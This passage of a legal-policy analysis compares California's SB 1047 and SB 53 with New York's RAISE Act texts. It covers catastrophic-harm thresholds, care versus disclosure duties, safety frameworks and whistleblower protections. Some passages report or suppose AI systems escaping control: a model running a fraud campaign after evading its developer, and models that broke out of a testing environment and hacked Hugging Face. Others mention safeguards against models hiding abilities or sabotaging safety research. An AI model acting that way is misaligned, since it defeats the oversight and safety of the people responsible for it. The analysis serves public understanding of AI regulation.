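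- **Obscure sources.** A procedure may appear only in an old dissertation that a few specialist libraries hold. An ordinary person could not reasonably find it, so SB 1047's exclusion would probably not have applied. Under the enacted laws, the developer can argue that the dissertation is public and that the model's answer closely resembles it.
- **Scattered sources.** A model may combine fragments from 30 papers into one working procedure. Each fragment is public, which would have given the developer an argument under SB 1047. The enacted laws make that argument weaker, because no public source has the procedure in a similar form.

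The three bills also differ on whether information available from other AI models counts as public. Under SB 1047, it did if people could get it from a small, freely available model below the bill's thresholds. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act do not count information as public if it is available only from foundation models, so a developer is not excused because another company carelessly released a model that provides the same information.

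The exclusion for other software protects a developer whose model happened to be part of a larger system. If an email program uses a model to summarise messages, and attackers get in through an unrelated flaw in the program, the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion adds little in the enacted laws because their main definition already requires a material contribution. SB 1047 applied a narrower test, based on whether the model had contributed to the other software's ability to cause the harm.

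SB 53 and the final RAISE Act also exclude any loss in the value of equity, meaning shares and other ownership stakes. If an attack destroys $300 million of a company's equipment and the company's market value falls by $4 billion, only the $300 million counts. SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE text had no such rule, so a lawyer could have argued that falling share prices were damages to "rights in money or property". The enacted laws are less clear about lost sales, because a factory that stands idle for a month loses revenue but may not lose any property.

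The enacted laws also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, which would cover a military operation that used a frontier model. The June 2025 RAISE text had none of these exclusions.

### A cyberattack causing $600 million of damage

Suppose a cyberattack on a regional electricity grid causes $600 million in damage and injures nobody. SB 1047 would have covered it, because a grid is critical infrastructure and the damage exceeds $500 million. The bill would have applied even if the model had only given human hackers precise instructions for the attack.

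If the target had been a clothing retailer, the infrastructure item would not have applied, but the attack would still have counted if the model had acted with limited human oversight and committed a crime, or if a court had found the harm comparable to those on the list. SB 1047 also adjusted its $500 million threshold for inflation each year. At 3% inflation, the threshold would have passed $600 million at the seventh adjustment, and the attack would no longer have counted.

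The June 2025 RAISE text, SB 53 and the final RAISE Act would not cover this attack based on its damage alone, because $600 million is below their $1 billion threshold. If the power failure also seriously injured 60 hospital patients, SB 53 and the final RAISE Act would cover the attack, provided that the model had acted without meaningful human oversight or had evaded control. The June 2025 text still would not cover it, because it required 100 casualties.

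The enacted laws define a risk, so the actual damage does not settle whether they apply. If a developer's tests show that its model could bring down a much larger grid on its own and cause $3 billion in property damage, the developer has a catastrophic risk to manage, regardless of what the first attack cost.

### Many small frauds that add up to $1 billion

A model acting on its own might trick 500,000 people into sending it $2,000 each, for a total of exactly $1 billion. SB 1047 would have covered this because fraud is a crime that requires intent, the losses exceed $500 million, and its provision on autonomous crime did not require the losses to come from a single incident. The June 2025 RAISE text would also have covered it, since it applied to losses of "at least" $1 billion and had no single-incident rule.

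SB 53 and the final RAISE Act require losses of more than $1 billion, so the case falls one dollar short. Raising each theft to $2,100 would meet that threshold. Both laws also cover theft by false pretense. The larger problem is that the losses must arise from a single incident. California's legislators deleted the words "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have covered a fraud campaign. A court would probably infer from the deletion that they did not want separate frauds added together.

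A prosecutor could make two arguments in reply. First, neither law defines an incident, so an automated campaign started by one command could be a single incident with many victims. Second, if the model had escaped its developer's control before it began stealing, the escape could be the single incident from which all the losses arose. The second argument is stronger because evading control is a separate item on the list, but it does not help when the criminals using the model control it. In that case, the fraud would also fall outside the June 2025 text if the criminals meaningfully intervened in what the model did.

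### A model that repeats published weapon information

Suppose a model explains in general terms how nerve agents affect the body, as an encyclopedia does, and a user later makes one and kills 200 people. None of the texts is likely to hold the developer responsible, but they exclude the case in different ways.

If a model gave a user only a general explanation available in any library, and the user then carried out an attack, SB 1047 would have excluded the harm because an ordinary person could find the information elsewhere. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act have a similar exclusion, and a general explanation isn't expert-level assistance anyway. The June 2025 RAISE text had no such exclusion, so the developer would have had to argue that the explanation did not materially enable the attack and was not a substantial factor in it. That argument is strong, but it depends on the facts of the attack,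 including what else the user knew and asked.

The answer changes if the model then corrects the user's failed attempts and suggests substitutes for hard-to-buy ingredients. That is much closer to expert-level assistance, and no published source contains advice on that user's particular mistakes. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act would treat the foreseeable risk of such help as catastrophic, and SB 1047 would probably have counted the resulting deaths as a critical harm. The June 2025 text of the RAISE Act could also have covered those deaths if the developer had failed to take reasonable precautions against a probable misuse.

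## A duty to take care or a duty to disclose

SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE text would have required developers to keep the risk of disaster reasonably low. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act require large developers to publish a plan for managing that risk, follow it, and describe it truthfully, but each developer decides how demanding its plan is.

A developer can meet some of these duties and fail others. Suppose it promises in its plan to test every year whether its models can help build biological weapons. If it runs the tests and reports the results honestly, it has followed its plan and told the truth. But it has still failed to take reasonable care if a careful company would have tested every new model before release.

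### Reasonable care in SB 1047

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of an early version of SB 1047, cites the existing rule in California's Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill". A court asks what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same position. In 1947 the federal judge Learned Hand framed the question as a comparison between the burden of a precaution (B) and the probability (P) and size (L) of the loss it would prevent. Skipping the precaution is careless if

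B < P × L

If a $5 million safeguard would remove a 1% chance of a $1 billion disaster, it would prevent an expected loss of $10 million, so a careful developer would pay for it. Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Much of the dispute over a duty to take care stems from the lack of that estimate.

In AGORA's copy of SB 1047, the developer's duties began before training. The developer had to put reasonable cybersecurity protections in place, write a safety and security protocol, and take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks of critical harm. Before releasing the model or using it for anything other than training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to implement appropriate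 safeguards. It also had to take reasonable care that people could trace the model's actions and any resulting harm back to the model.

The protocol had to specify protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the duty of reasonable care. It also had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. Senior staff had to make sure that employees implemented the protocol "as written".

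SB 1047 also banned the use or release of a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Because the ban did not mention care or knowledge, a developer that tested diligently but missed a serious flaw could have met the duty of care and still broken the ban by releasing the model. Training and "reasonable evaluation" were exempt, though testing a dangerous model in a poorly secured environment would probably not have counted as reasonable.

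To decide whether a developer had exercised reasonable care, a court would have considered four factors, which the bill called "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol
- how faithfully the developer had implemented and followed it
- whether the protocol and its implementation were worse than, similar to or better than those of developers of comparably powerful models
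- how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm

The comparison with other developers would have given courts a benchmark before any official standard existed. This benchmark would have been weak if the whole industry was lax, but no factor was conclusive, so a court could still have found a developer careless even if its competitors were no better. The bill would also have required developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from federal standards bodies. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency was to issue yearly guidance on preventing unreasonable risks.

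The March 2024 version was stricter. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a developer had to determine before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability, and certify its answer under penalty of perjury. If it could not, it had to add safeguards and could not begin training while an unreasonable risk remained. The final bill regulated how developers prepared for training but no longer prohibited training itself.

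### Safeguards and deployment in the June 2025 RAISE text

New York's legislature stated its outside standard in fewer words. The June 2025 RAISE text, as printed by the New York State Senate, required a large developer to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a frontier model. It also prohibited deployment that would create such a risk. The text did not use the phrase "reasonable care" or list any factors, so a court would have had to decide which safeguards were appropriate.

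"Deploy" in this text included a company's own use of its model, so the ban covered internal use, as SB 1047's did. But New York required safeguards only before deployment, while SB 1047's duties began before training. New York also exempted all evaluation of frontier models, whether or not it was reasonable.

The think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the deployment ban under "strict liability", which means liability without fault. Under strict liability, for example, a tiger's owner is liable for a mauling however strong the cage was. The label partly fits, because the ban had no exception for a developer that was unaware of the risk. But the Attorney General would still have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, and an accident alone does not prove that.

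The June 2025 text required the safety and security protocol to describe "reasonable protections and procedures" that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm. An earlier draft, S6953-A, also required enough detail for a third party to check whether the developer was following its protocol, according to the New York State Senate's print. Legislators removed that clause before the final vote.

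### The frontier AI framework

SB 53 has no general duty of reasonable care and no deployment ban. The closest it comes to a duty of care is a legislative finding that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The final RAISE Act has a nearly identical passage. A finding can help a court interpret a law, but it does not oblige a developer to do anything.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. Under the text published by the California Legislature, a developer that doesn't follow its own framework faces a civil penalty, even if nobody is hurt. The law makes a company's published promises enforceable but sets no minimum for what the company must promise.

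The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

1. building national and international standards and accepted industry practices into the framework
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
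5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. organising the company so that staff carry out these processes
10. managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

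The final RAISE Act lists the same ten subjects as SB 53, in the same order, and only the introduction to the list differs. SB 53 requires a framework that "describes how" the developer "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's text requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" it. The words "in detail" would help New York challenge a framework that covers a subject in one vague sentence. "Handles" implies that the developer is doing something about the subject, but neither verb sets a standard for how well the developer must do it.

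DIGIT's rules could explain how much detail is enough. A rule requiring particular safeguards would be harder to defend, because the act leaves that choice to the developer.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that nothing in SB 53 prevents a large company from saying, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. This slightly overstates the gap. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a statement that the company has no protocols arguably does not qualify. But a company can satisfy the definition with a test that reveals little, or with a danger threshold so high that no model will reach it.

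### Changing the plan

Under both enacted laws, a large frontier developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer does not need anyone's approval, and neither law requires the justification to be persuasive.

The 30-day period leaves unclear which framework binds a developer between changing its framework and publishing the change. Suppose a developer weakens a safeguard on 1 June, releases a model on 2 June that the old framework would have blocked, and publishes the new framework on 1 July. The developer can argue that it followed the framework in force on the release date. The Attorney General can reply that the law requires a developer to comply with its published framework, which was still the old one on that date. The Attorney General's reading fits the law's purpose better, since a public commitment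 means little if the company can secretly withdraw it. But the developer can point out that the grace period seems to imply that changes take effect before publication.

SB 1047 gave developers 30 days to publish material changes to their protocols. The June 2025 RAISE text required publication but set no deadline, and neither bill required developers to justify the changes. Such changes mattered less under those bills because changing a protocol did not release a developer from the duty to prevent unreasonable risk.

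### False statements

SB 53 and the final RAISE Act prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They also prohibit large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Both rules cover statements outside official documents, so they could apply to what a chief executive says in an interview.

Both laws exempt a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer must meet both conditions, so sincerely believing a claim that no competent engineer would have believed is not enough. A court applying the exemption would judge whether the developer had reasonable grounds for what it said about a risk, but neither law would let the court judge whether the developer had controlled that risk reasonably.

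The June 2025 RAISE text prohibited developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the documents it required, so the Attorney General would have had to prove what the developer knew. SB 1047 prohibited false or misleading statements about a developer's protocol only where they already violated another state law, so it would have added little to the existing rules on deception.

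| | SB 1047 | June 2025 RAISE text | SB 53 | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside standard of conduct | Reasonable care | Appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk | None | None |
| Ban on deployment at unreasonable risk | Yes, including internal use | Yes, including internal use | No | No |
| Required quality of the plan | Protections that would satisfy reasonable care | Reasonable protections | Ten subjects, but no minimum level of protection | Ten subjects in detail, but no minimum level of protection |
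| Duty to follow the plan | Implement it as written | Implement it | Implement and comply with it | Implement and comply with it |
| Publishing material changes | Within 30 days | No stated deadline | Within 30 days, with a justification | Within 30 days, with a justification |
| False statements | Only if they already violate state law | Only if the developer makes them knowingly | Unless made reasonably and in good faith | Unless made reasonably and in good faith |

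### A weak framework that the developer follows

Suppose a large developer publishes a framework that covers all ten subjects. For biological weapons, it promises to give each model a multiple-choice quiz and to add safeguards only if the model answers at least 95% of the questions correctly. Its competitors test their models by having experts try to plan an attack with the model's help. The developer's scientists warn that the quiz misses the most dangerous abilities. One model scores 80%, the developer releases it without safeguards, and a small group uses its expert-level advice to make a pathogen that kills 300 people.

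Under SB 1047, the developer would have been in breach before the release, because its protocol did not specify protections that would amount to reasonable care. Of the four factors, only the developer's adherence to its protocol would have helped its case. The protocol was poor and worse than its competitors', and the developer had ignored its own scientists. The Attorney General could also have argued that the release broke the ban, since an attack was foreseeable and experts could have tested for the danger.

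The June 2025 RAISE text would probably have led to the same result, though causation would have been harder to argue. The developer had not implemented appropriate safeguards. But the text also required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and the developer could have denied this because humans carried out the attack. That defence could still have succeeded, though the scientists' warning would have weakened it.

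The developer has followed its framework, and the deaths alone do not put it in breach of SB 53. It could still have broken the law in other ways, such as by failing to report the attack. If it told the public that the model could not help with biological weapons, the Attorney General could use the scientists' warning to show that the statement was misleading and unreasonable. If the framework had instead admitted that the quiz was crude and that the company accepted the risk, the Attorney General would have no false statement to punish.

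The result under the final RAISE Act would be almost the same. New York's Attorney General could also argue that the framework did not describe "in detail" how the company handled biological risks, but that argument would fail if the framework described the company's test at length and precisely, even if the test was bad.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) says both enacted laws use a "broad standard", because New York dropped the limits on causation in its June 2025 text. In this case, though, the broader wording would affect only what the developer had to plan for and disclose, because neither law holds the developer responsible for failing to prevent the attack.

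### An alleged departure from a stronger framework

An early dispute over SB 53 concerned a company's own commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said the model had reached the high-risk threshold but that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

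OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report it published with the model. That report described narrower circumstances in which the framework required the extra safeguards.

If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI violated SB 53 even if the model never hurt anyone, because the law penalises a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework. On OpenAI's reading, the company did follow its framework. SB 53 gives courts no rule for resolving ambiguities in a framework. A court might interpret unclear wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts, but a framework is not a contract between the company and the public.

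A company can explain an existing commitment wherever it likes. But if the explanation in the safety report narrowed OpenAI's commitment, it was arguably a material modification, and OpenAI had to publish a revised framework with a justification. Whether OpenAI's reading was reasonable would also matter if the state accused it of misleading people about its compliance.

To address this problem, SB 1047 required a protocol to be objective and specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it, so a developer could not easily have relied on ambiguity in its own protocol. S6953-A had a similar rule, which legislators removed before passing the June 2025 RAISE text. Under that text, the dispute would have been about whether the company had implemented its protocol and, separately, whether its safeguards were appropriate. The final RAISE Act follows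 SB 53 and would leave the same uncertainty in New York from January 2027.

The enacted laws also create an awkward incentive for companies to promise little. The company in the first case promised almost nothing and has little to fear from the rule on compliance, while a company that promises strong safeguards gives the Attorney General more to enforce. Customers, employees and competitors may still push companies to promise more, but a cautious lawyer will advise them to promise less or to keep their promises vague.

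### Ordinary negligence law and the suit against OpenAI

Neither enacted law replaces the general duty of care. Both state that their duties are cumulative with those under other laws, as did SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE text. The families of the 300 victims could therefore sue the developer for negligence, and complying with SB 53 would not protect it. The families could use the developer's published framework as evidence and compare it with those of its competitors. They would still have to show that the model contributed to the deaths and that the attackers' crimes were foreseeable. Even if they won, the damages could exceed the developer's assets.

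State governments are already trying to apply older laws to AI companies. On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its models escaped an offline testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", given how OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous. That resembles a negligence argument, but International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance.

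Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and wants a judge to order the company to change its practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

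The suit shows that the state can try to enforce something like a duty to take care without waiting for mass casualties. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state could also sue under it for a breach of SB 53.

Under SB 1047, the state could have brought a case about unsafe testing more directly, because the duty of care began before training. It would still have needed to connect the poor testing environment to an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is much harder to show than unauthorised access to another company's servers. The safeguards duty in the June 2025 RAISE text would not have applied until the company deployed the model, and evaluation did not count as deployment.

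Other suits may be harder to win. Florida has sued OpenAI on the theory that ChatGPT is a defective product. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* calls it an open question whether that theory will survive in court, because product liability law developed around physical goods and a chatbot's answers vary with each conversation.

### The argument for disclosure

Supporters of disclosure argue that AI safety is too immature for a legislature to tell companies which tests and safeguards to use, because engineers do not yet agree on which ones work. SB 53's findings refer to building a "robust and transparent evidence environment", and published frameworks let researchers compare approaches before any of them becomes compulsory.

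Supporters of a duty of care usually argue that it can work before safety rules are settled. Courts applied negligence law to cars and aircraft while engineers were still learning how to make them safe, and what counts as reasonable changes as knowledge improves. But a court can compare a developer with its competitors only if it can find out what they do. Disclosure therefore helps courts develop a standard of care. This is a good reason to require disclosure first, but a weaker reason never to impose a duty of care.

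Another part of the argument is that judges and juries would have to decide difficult scientific questions, often after a disaster has made the danger look obvious. The AI Alliance Association, an industry group, made a related objection to the June 2025 RAISE text. According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the group said that developers cannot possibly foresee every harm their products could be used for. The group also predicted that companies would keep advanced models out of New York.

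That objection applies to a stricter duty than the one in the bill. The June 2025 text prohibited only unreasonable risks and excluded misuse that a developer could not reasonably have foreseen. SB 53 also requires developers to look ahead, since its duties concern foreseeable risks. The concern about hindsight is more serious. A jury could decide that a company that ran ten good tests should have run an eleventh, and that uncertainty may lead the company to delay a useful model. SB 1047's yearly state guidance would have reduced the uncertainty, but following it would not have guaranteed that a court found the developer careful.

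Supporters of disclosure worry about judges and juries, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that negligence law already punishes carelessness and so makes a new care duty unnecessary. If negligence law already applies to AI developers, courts will have to judge the unsettled science anyway, and SB 1047 would at least have given them four factors to consider. Negligence suits also usually begin after someone has been harmed, so a care duty that the Attorney General can enforce before a release does more to prevent a disaster that no company could afford to pay for.

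### The argument for a care duty

The case for a duty of care starts with what SB 53 lets a company leave out of its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the law does not require developers' commitments to reach any particular level, or require a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a deployed model to reduce it. Defenders of SB 53 can answer that the framework must explain how the developer applies safeguards when its assessments reveal a danger, and that the developer must then follow the framework. This constrains a developer whose framework sets a firm rule, such as "we will not release a model that fails this test". But if the framework leaves the decision to the judgement of senior managers, they can review the danger, release the model and still comply.

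The group also argues that a company can discard an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new policy. SB 53 provides a check on this by requiring the company to explain the change in public, where employees, journalists and investors can respond. A misleading explanation may break the rule on false statements, but an honest one, such as "our competitors have dropped this safeguard and we cannot afford to keep it", breaks no rule. The check therefore depends on whether public criticism hurts the company more than keeping the safeguard would.

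The group concludes from these gaps that developers need to be held to a standard they did not write. In November 2025 it cited the June 2025 RAISE text, which New York had not yet replaced, as a better model. It also quotes Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

The conclusion is persuasive for a company that follows a weak framework, because neither enacted law lets the state challenge the company's choice of safeguards. But a general duty of reasonable care may not be the best remedy, since developers would still have to guess what a court might later consider reasonable. The group's proposed federal law would reduce the guesswork by letting agencies turn good industry practices into minimum safety measures and enforce them. Agencies could update those measures as the science improved, though they would need enough expertise to tell good tests from poor ones.

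## What the public sees and what only the government sees

SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General see in detail how a developer managed risk, while the public saw redacted documents. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act require developers to publish more about each released model but give the state less access to the safety plan behind it. Neither enacted law requires a company to tell the public about a dangerous model that it uses only internally. Companies report on those models confidentially to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and to DIGIT in New York.

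| Information | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Public, with redactions; full copy to the Attorney General on request | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions |
| Results of risk tests on a released model | Attorney General, in a signed statement | Public, in summary, from large developers | Public, in summary, from large developers |
| Risks of a model used internally | Attorney General, in a signed statement | Cal OES, in confidence, from large developers | DIGIT, in confidence, from large developers |
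| Major owners of the developer | Nobody | Nobody | DIGIT, from large developers |
| Employees' warnings | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner, who could publish them | Attorney General, federal authorities or managers | No provision |

### Safety plans and transparency reports

SB 1047, as AGORA reproduces it, would have required a developer to publish a redacted copy of its safety and security protocol before it began training a covered model. Outsiders could have read the plan months before the model existed, but they would not have learned how the model performed in its tests. The developer would have had to record those tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, but could have kept the records to itself. The public would also have received a redacted audit report.

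SB 53's transparency reports give the public some of that information. In them, a large frontier developer must summarise the results of its risk assessments, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' transparency reports identical, and the required contents do match item by item.

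A developer can include this information in its system card, the longer document that many companies already publish with a new model. It can also publish it on the day of release, so outsiders may have no chance to object before customers start using the model. Neither act sets a minimum level of detail for the summaries. A developer that used no outside evaluators only has to say so.

The developer also has some control over when it owes a new report. A "substantially modified" model requires one, and the developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is large enough. Suppose a developer updates a model every month, and no single update changes much. If it compares each version only with the previous one, the model could change a great deal over a year without a new report. Comparing each version with the last one it reported on would avoid this, but neither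 act requires that method.

### Redactions

All three measures let developers remove sensitive passages from the documents they publish. SB 1047 allowed a redaction if it was "reasonably necessary" to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that state or federal law makes confidential. SB 53 drops "reasonably", which makes the test stricter on its face, but it also allows redactions to protect the developer's cybersecurity and US national security. New York copied SB 53's rule in the RAISE Act.

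| | SB 1047 | SB 53 and final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer explain a redaction? | No | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows |
| Can the state see the full text on request? | Yes, the Attorney General can | No specific right |
| How long must the developer keep the full text? | While the model is available, plus five years | Five years |

Suppose a company redacts the test score at which it adds safeguards against biological weapons. Under SB 1047, the public would have seen an unexplained gap, but the Attorney General could have asked for the full protocol and checked whether the company had a good reason. Under the enacted laws, the company must tell the public what it removed and why, such as "a numerical threshold, removed to protect trade secrets", but no state official has an automatic right to see the number.

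The Attorney General could still sue a large developer that redacted too much, arguing that the published document does not comply with the law. To prove this, the state would probably need the redacted text, which it would have to obtain through its general investigative powers or in the lawsuit. The company's public explanation is therefore a weaker check than SB 1047's right of access.

The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act lets DIGIT consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Such a rule could require unredacted copies, although the act does not mention them.

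### The signed compliance statement

SB 1047 would have required the developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a statement of compliance and send it to the Attorney General. The first statement would have been due within 30 days after the developer released the model or first used it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, and another would have been due every year while the model remained in commercial or public use.

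The statement had to assess how serious the critical harms from the model could be and the risk that the safety and security protocol would fail to prevent them even if the company followed it. It also had to describe how the officer had verified compliance, with the documents the officer had read, any testing done to support the statement, and contact details for outside parties who had helped.

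The enacted laws do not require a comparable admission about weaknesses in the company's plan. Under SB 1047, a developer that tested for biological risks with only a multiple-choice quiz would have had to tell the Attorney General how likely the quiz was to miss something. That statement would also have made it harder for a senior officer to claim later that nobody had told them about the problem. Under SB 53, the developer can describe the quiz and report the score.

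SB 1047 exempted the protocol and the audit report from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request documents that state agencies hold, but it had no specific exemption for compliance statements. If a journalist had requested one, the Attorney General would have had to release it or rely on a general exemption. A company's lawyers would have known this when they drafted the statement, which might have made it less frank.

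### Summaries of risk from internal use

Developers often use a model internally before releasing it, for example to write software or help with research. Under both enacted laws, a large frontier developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from such use. The default schedule is every three months. California lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule in writing, but New York requires DIGIT to agree to any alternative.

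New York's Department of Financial Services currently tells developers to file summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review. If the first reporting period is January to March 2027, its summaries will be due by 30 April.

The words "any assessment" make the channel depend on what the company chooses to assess. If a company tests its internal models once a year, it may have only one assessment to summarise, even if it reports quarterly. The company also decides how often its framework calls for a test. Neither act lists what a summary must contain.

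The states differ more in what officials can do with a summary. In California, Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 lets Cal OES and the Attorney General share incident reports and employees' warnings with other parts of government, but it does not list internal-use summaries among the documents they may share. The Attorney General, who can seek fines against a developer, may therefore never see its summaries.

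In New York, DIGIT may send these summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General where appropriate. It "may consider" risks to trade secrets or security when it shares them, but California officials must "strongly consider" such risks when they share reports under SB 53.

### Public-records exemptions and annual reports

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and covered employees' reports from the California Public Records Act. The final RAISE Act has a similar exemption from New York's Freedom of Information Law, but it appears to cite the wrong section. It exempts reports on internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send them is in section 1422.

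This probably happened because New York rearranged California's text. In SB 53, the duty to send internal-use summaries is in the same section as the framework and the transparency report, and the exemption refers to that section. New York moved the duty into its section on reporting but seems to have left the exemption referring to the section on transparency.

Someone who wanted to see a summary could argue that the exemption does not cover it, but DIGIT would have the better argument. The exemption cites section 1421, which requires no reports on internal use, so the exemption would apply to nothing if a court read it literally. The act also tells DIGIT to let developers submit the summaries "confidentially". Legislators could remove the doubt by changing the section number in the exemption.

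The public will get some information from annual reports to the legislature and the governor. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must report on the employee warnings that office has reviewed. The information in both reports is anonymised and aggregated. Neither report has to include anything from the internal-use summaries, so Californians may not even learn how many models caused concern.

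DIGIT's annual reports start a year later and can cover more. They must include anonymised information on incidents and anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. DIGIT could therefore describe patterns in the internal-use summaries without naming companies, as long as this did not compromise trade secrets or security. Anonymity may be hard to preserve in either state, because readers who know the industry could often guess which of a few large developers a report describes.

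### Who owns a developer

Only New York requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement about itself. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its filing portal on 10 November 2026. The statement must list every name the developer does business under, its principal address and New York offices, and three contacts who can answer the government's questions.

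If the developer or its ultimate parent is a private company, the statement must also list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of the developer or did so in the previous five years. Beneficial owners are those who benefit from the shares, even if someone else holds them. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more. Federal securities rules narrow this difference by already requiring most investors who pass 5% of a public company to disclose their holdings.

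The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes ownership. DIGIT could learn from these filings when a new investor gains influence over a company. Only large frontier developers have to file, so the requirement helps less with laboratories that claim to fall below the $500 million revenue threshold on the grounds that no large company controls them.

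It is unclear whether the public will see the ownership information. DIGIT's public list of filers must leave out the contact details, but the act neither requires DIGIT to publish the owners' names nor specifically exempts them from public-records requests.

### Employees who report dangers

A developer's staff may know about a danger that its documents don't mention. SB 1047 protected a wide group of people who reported concerns. Its definition of "employee" included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. They could report to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the bill's safety rules, or that any AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if the developer was breaking no law.

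SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but SB 53 does not protect them when they warn about dangers that break no law.

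| Person and warning | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher who reports a grave but lawful danger | Protected | Protected |
| Engineer with no safety role who reports a breach of the AI law | Protected | Protected by general labour law |
| Engineer with no safety role who reports a grave but lawful danger | Protected | Not protected |
| Outside contractor who tests models and reports a grave danger | Protected | Not protected |

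SB 53 does not protect employees who report dangers that break no law, and this gap matters because the act lets a company set its own safety standards. An engineer who trains a model may notice that the company's tests miss the model's most dangerous abilities. If the company has followed its framework and described the tests honestly, the engineer has no violation to report and could be fired for telling the Attorney General.

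SB 53 gives the employees it does cover strong remedies. An employee who sues for retaliation must show that their report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an employee who wins can recover reasonable legal fees.

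SB 53 also protects warnings to federal authorities and managers. Large frontier developers must send monthly updates on the investigation to employees who use the anonymous internal channel. Every quarter, the developer must share the employees' reports with its officers and directors, except any officer or director whom a report accuses.

Neither California measure specifically protects an employee who takes a warning to a newspaper. SB 1047 offered an indirect route to the public by letting the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner publish a complaint, or a summary of it, after removing confidential or dangerous details, but SB 53 has no equivalent provision.

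The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. New York's legislators had already cut the one in their own bill, and when they took over California's text, they copied its rules for frontier models but not the separate whistleblower chapter that SB 53 added to California's Labor Code.

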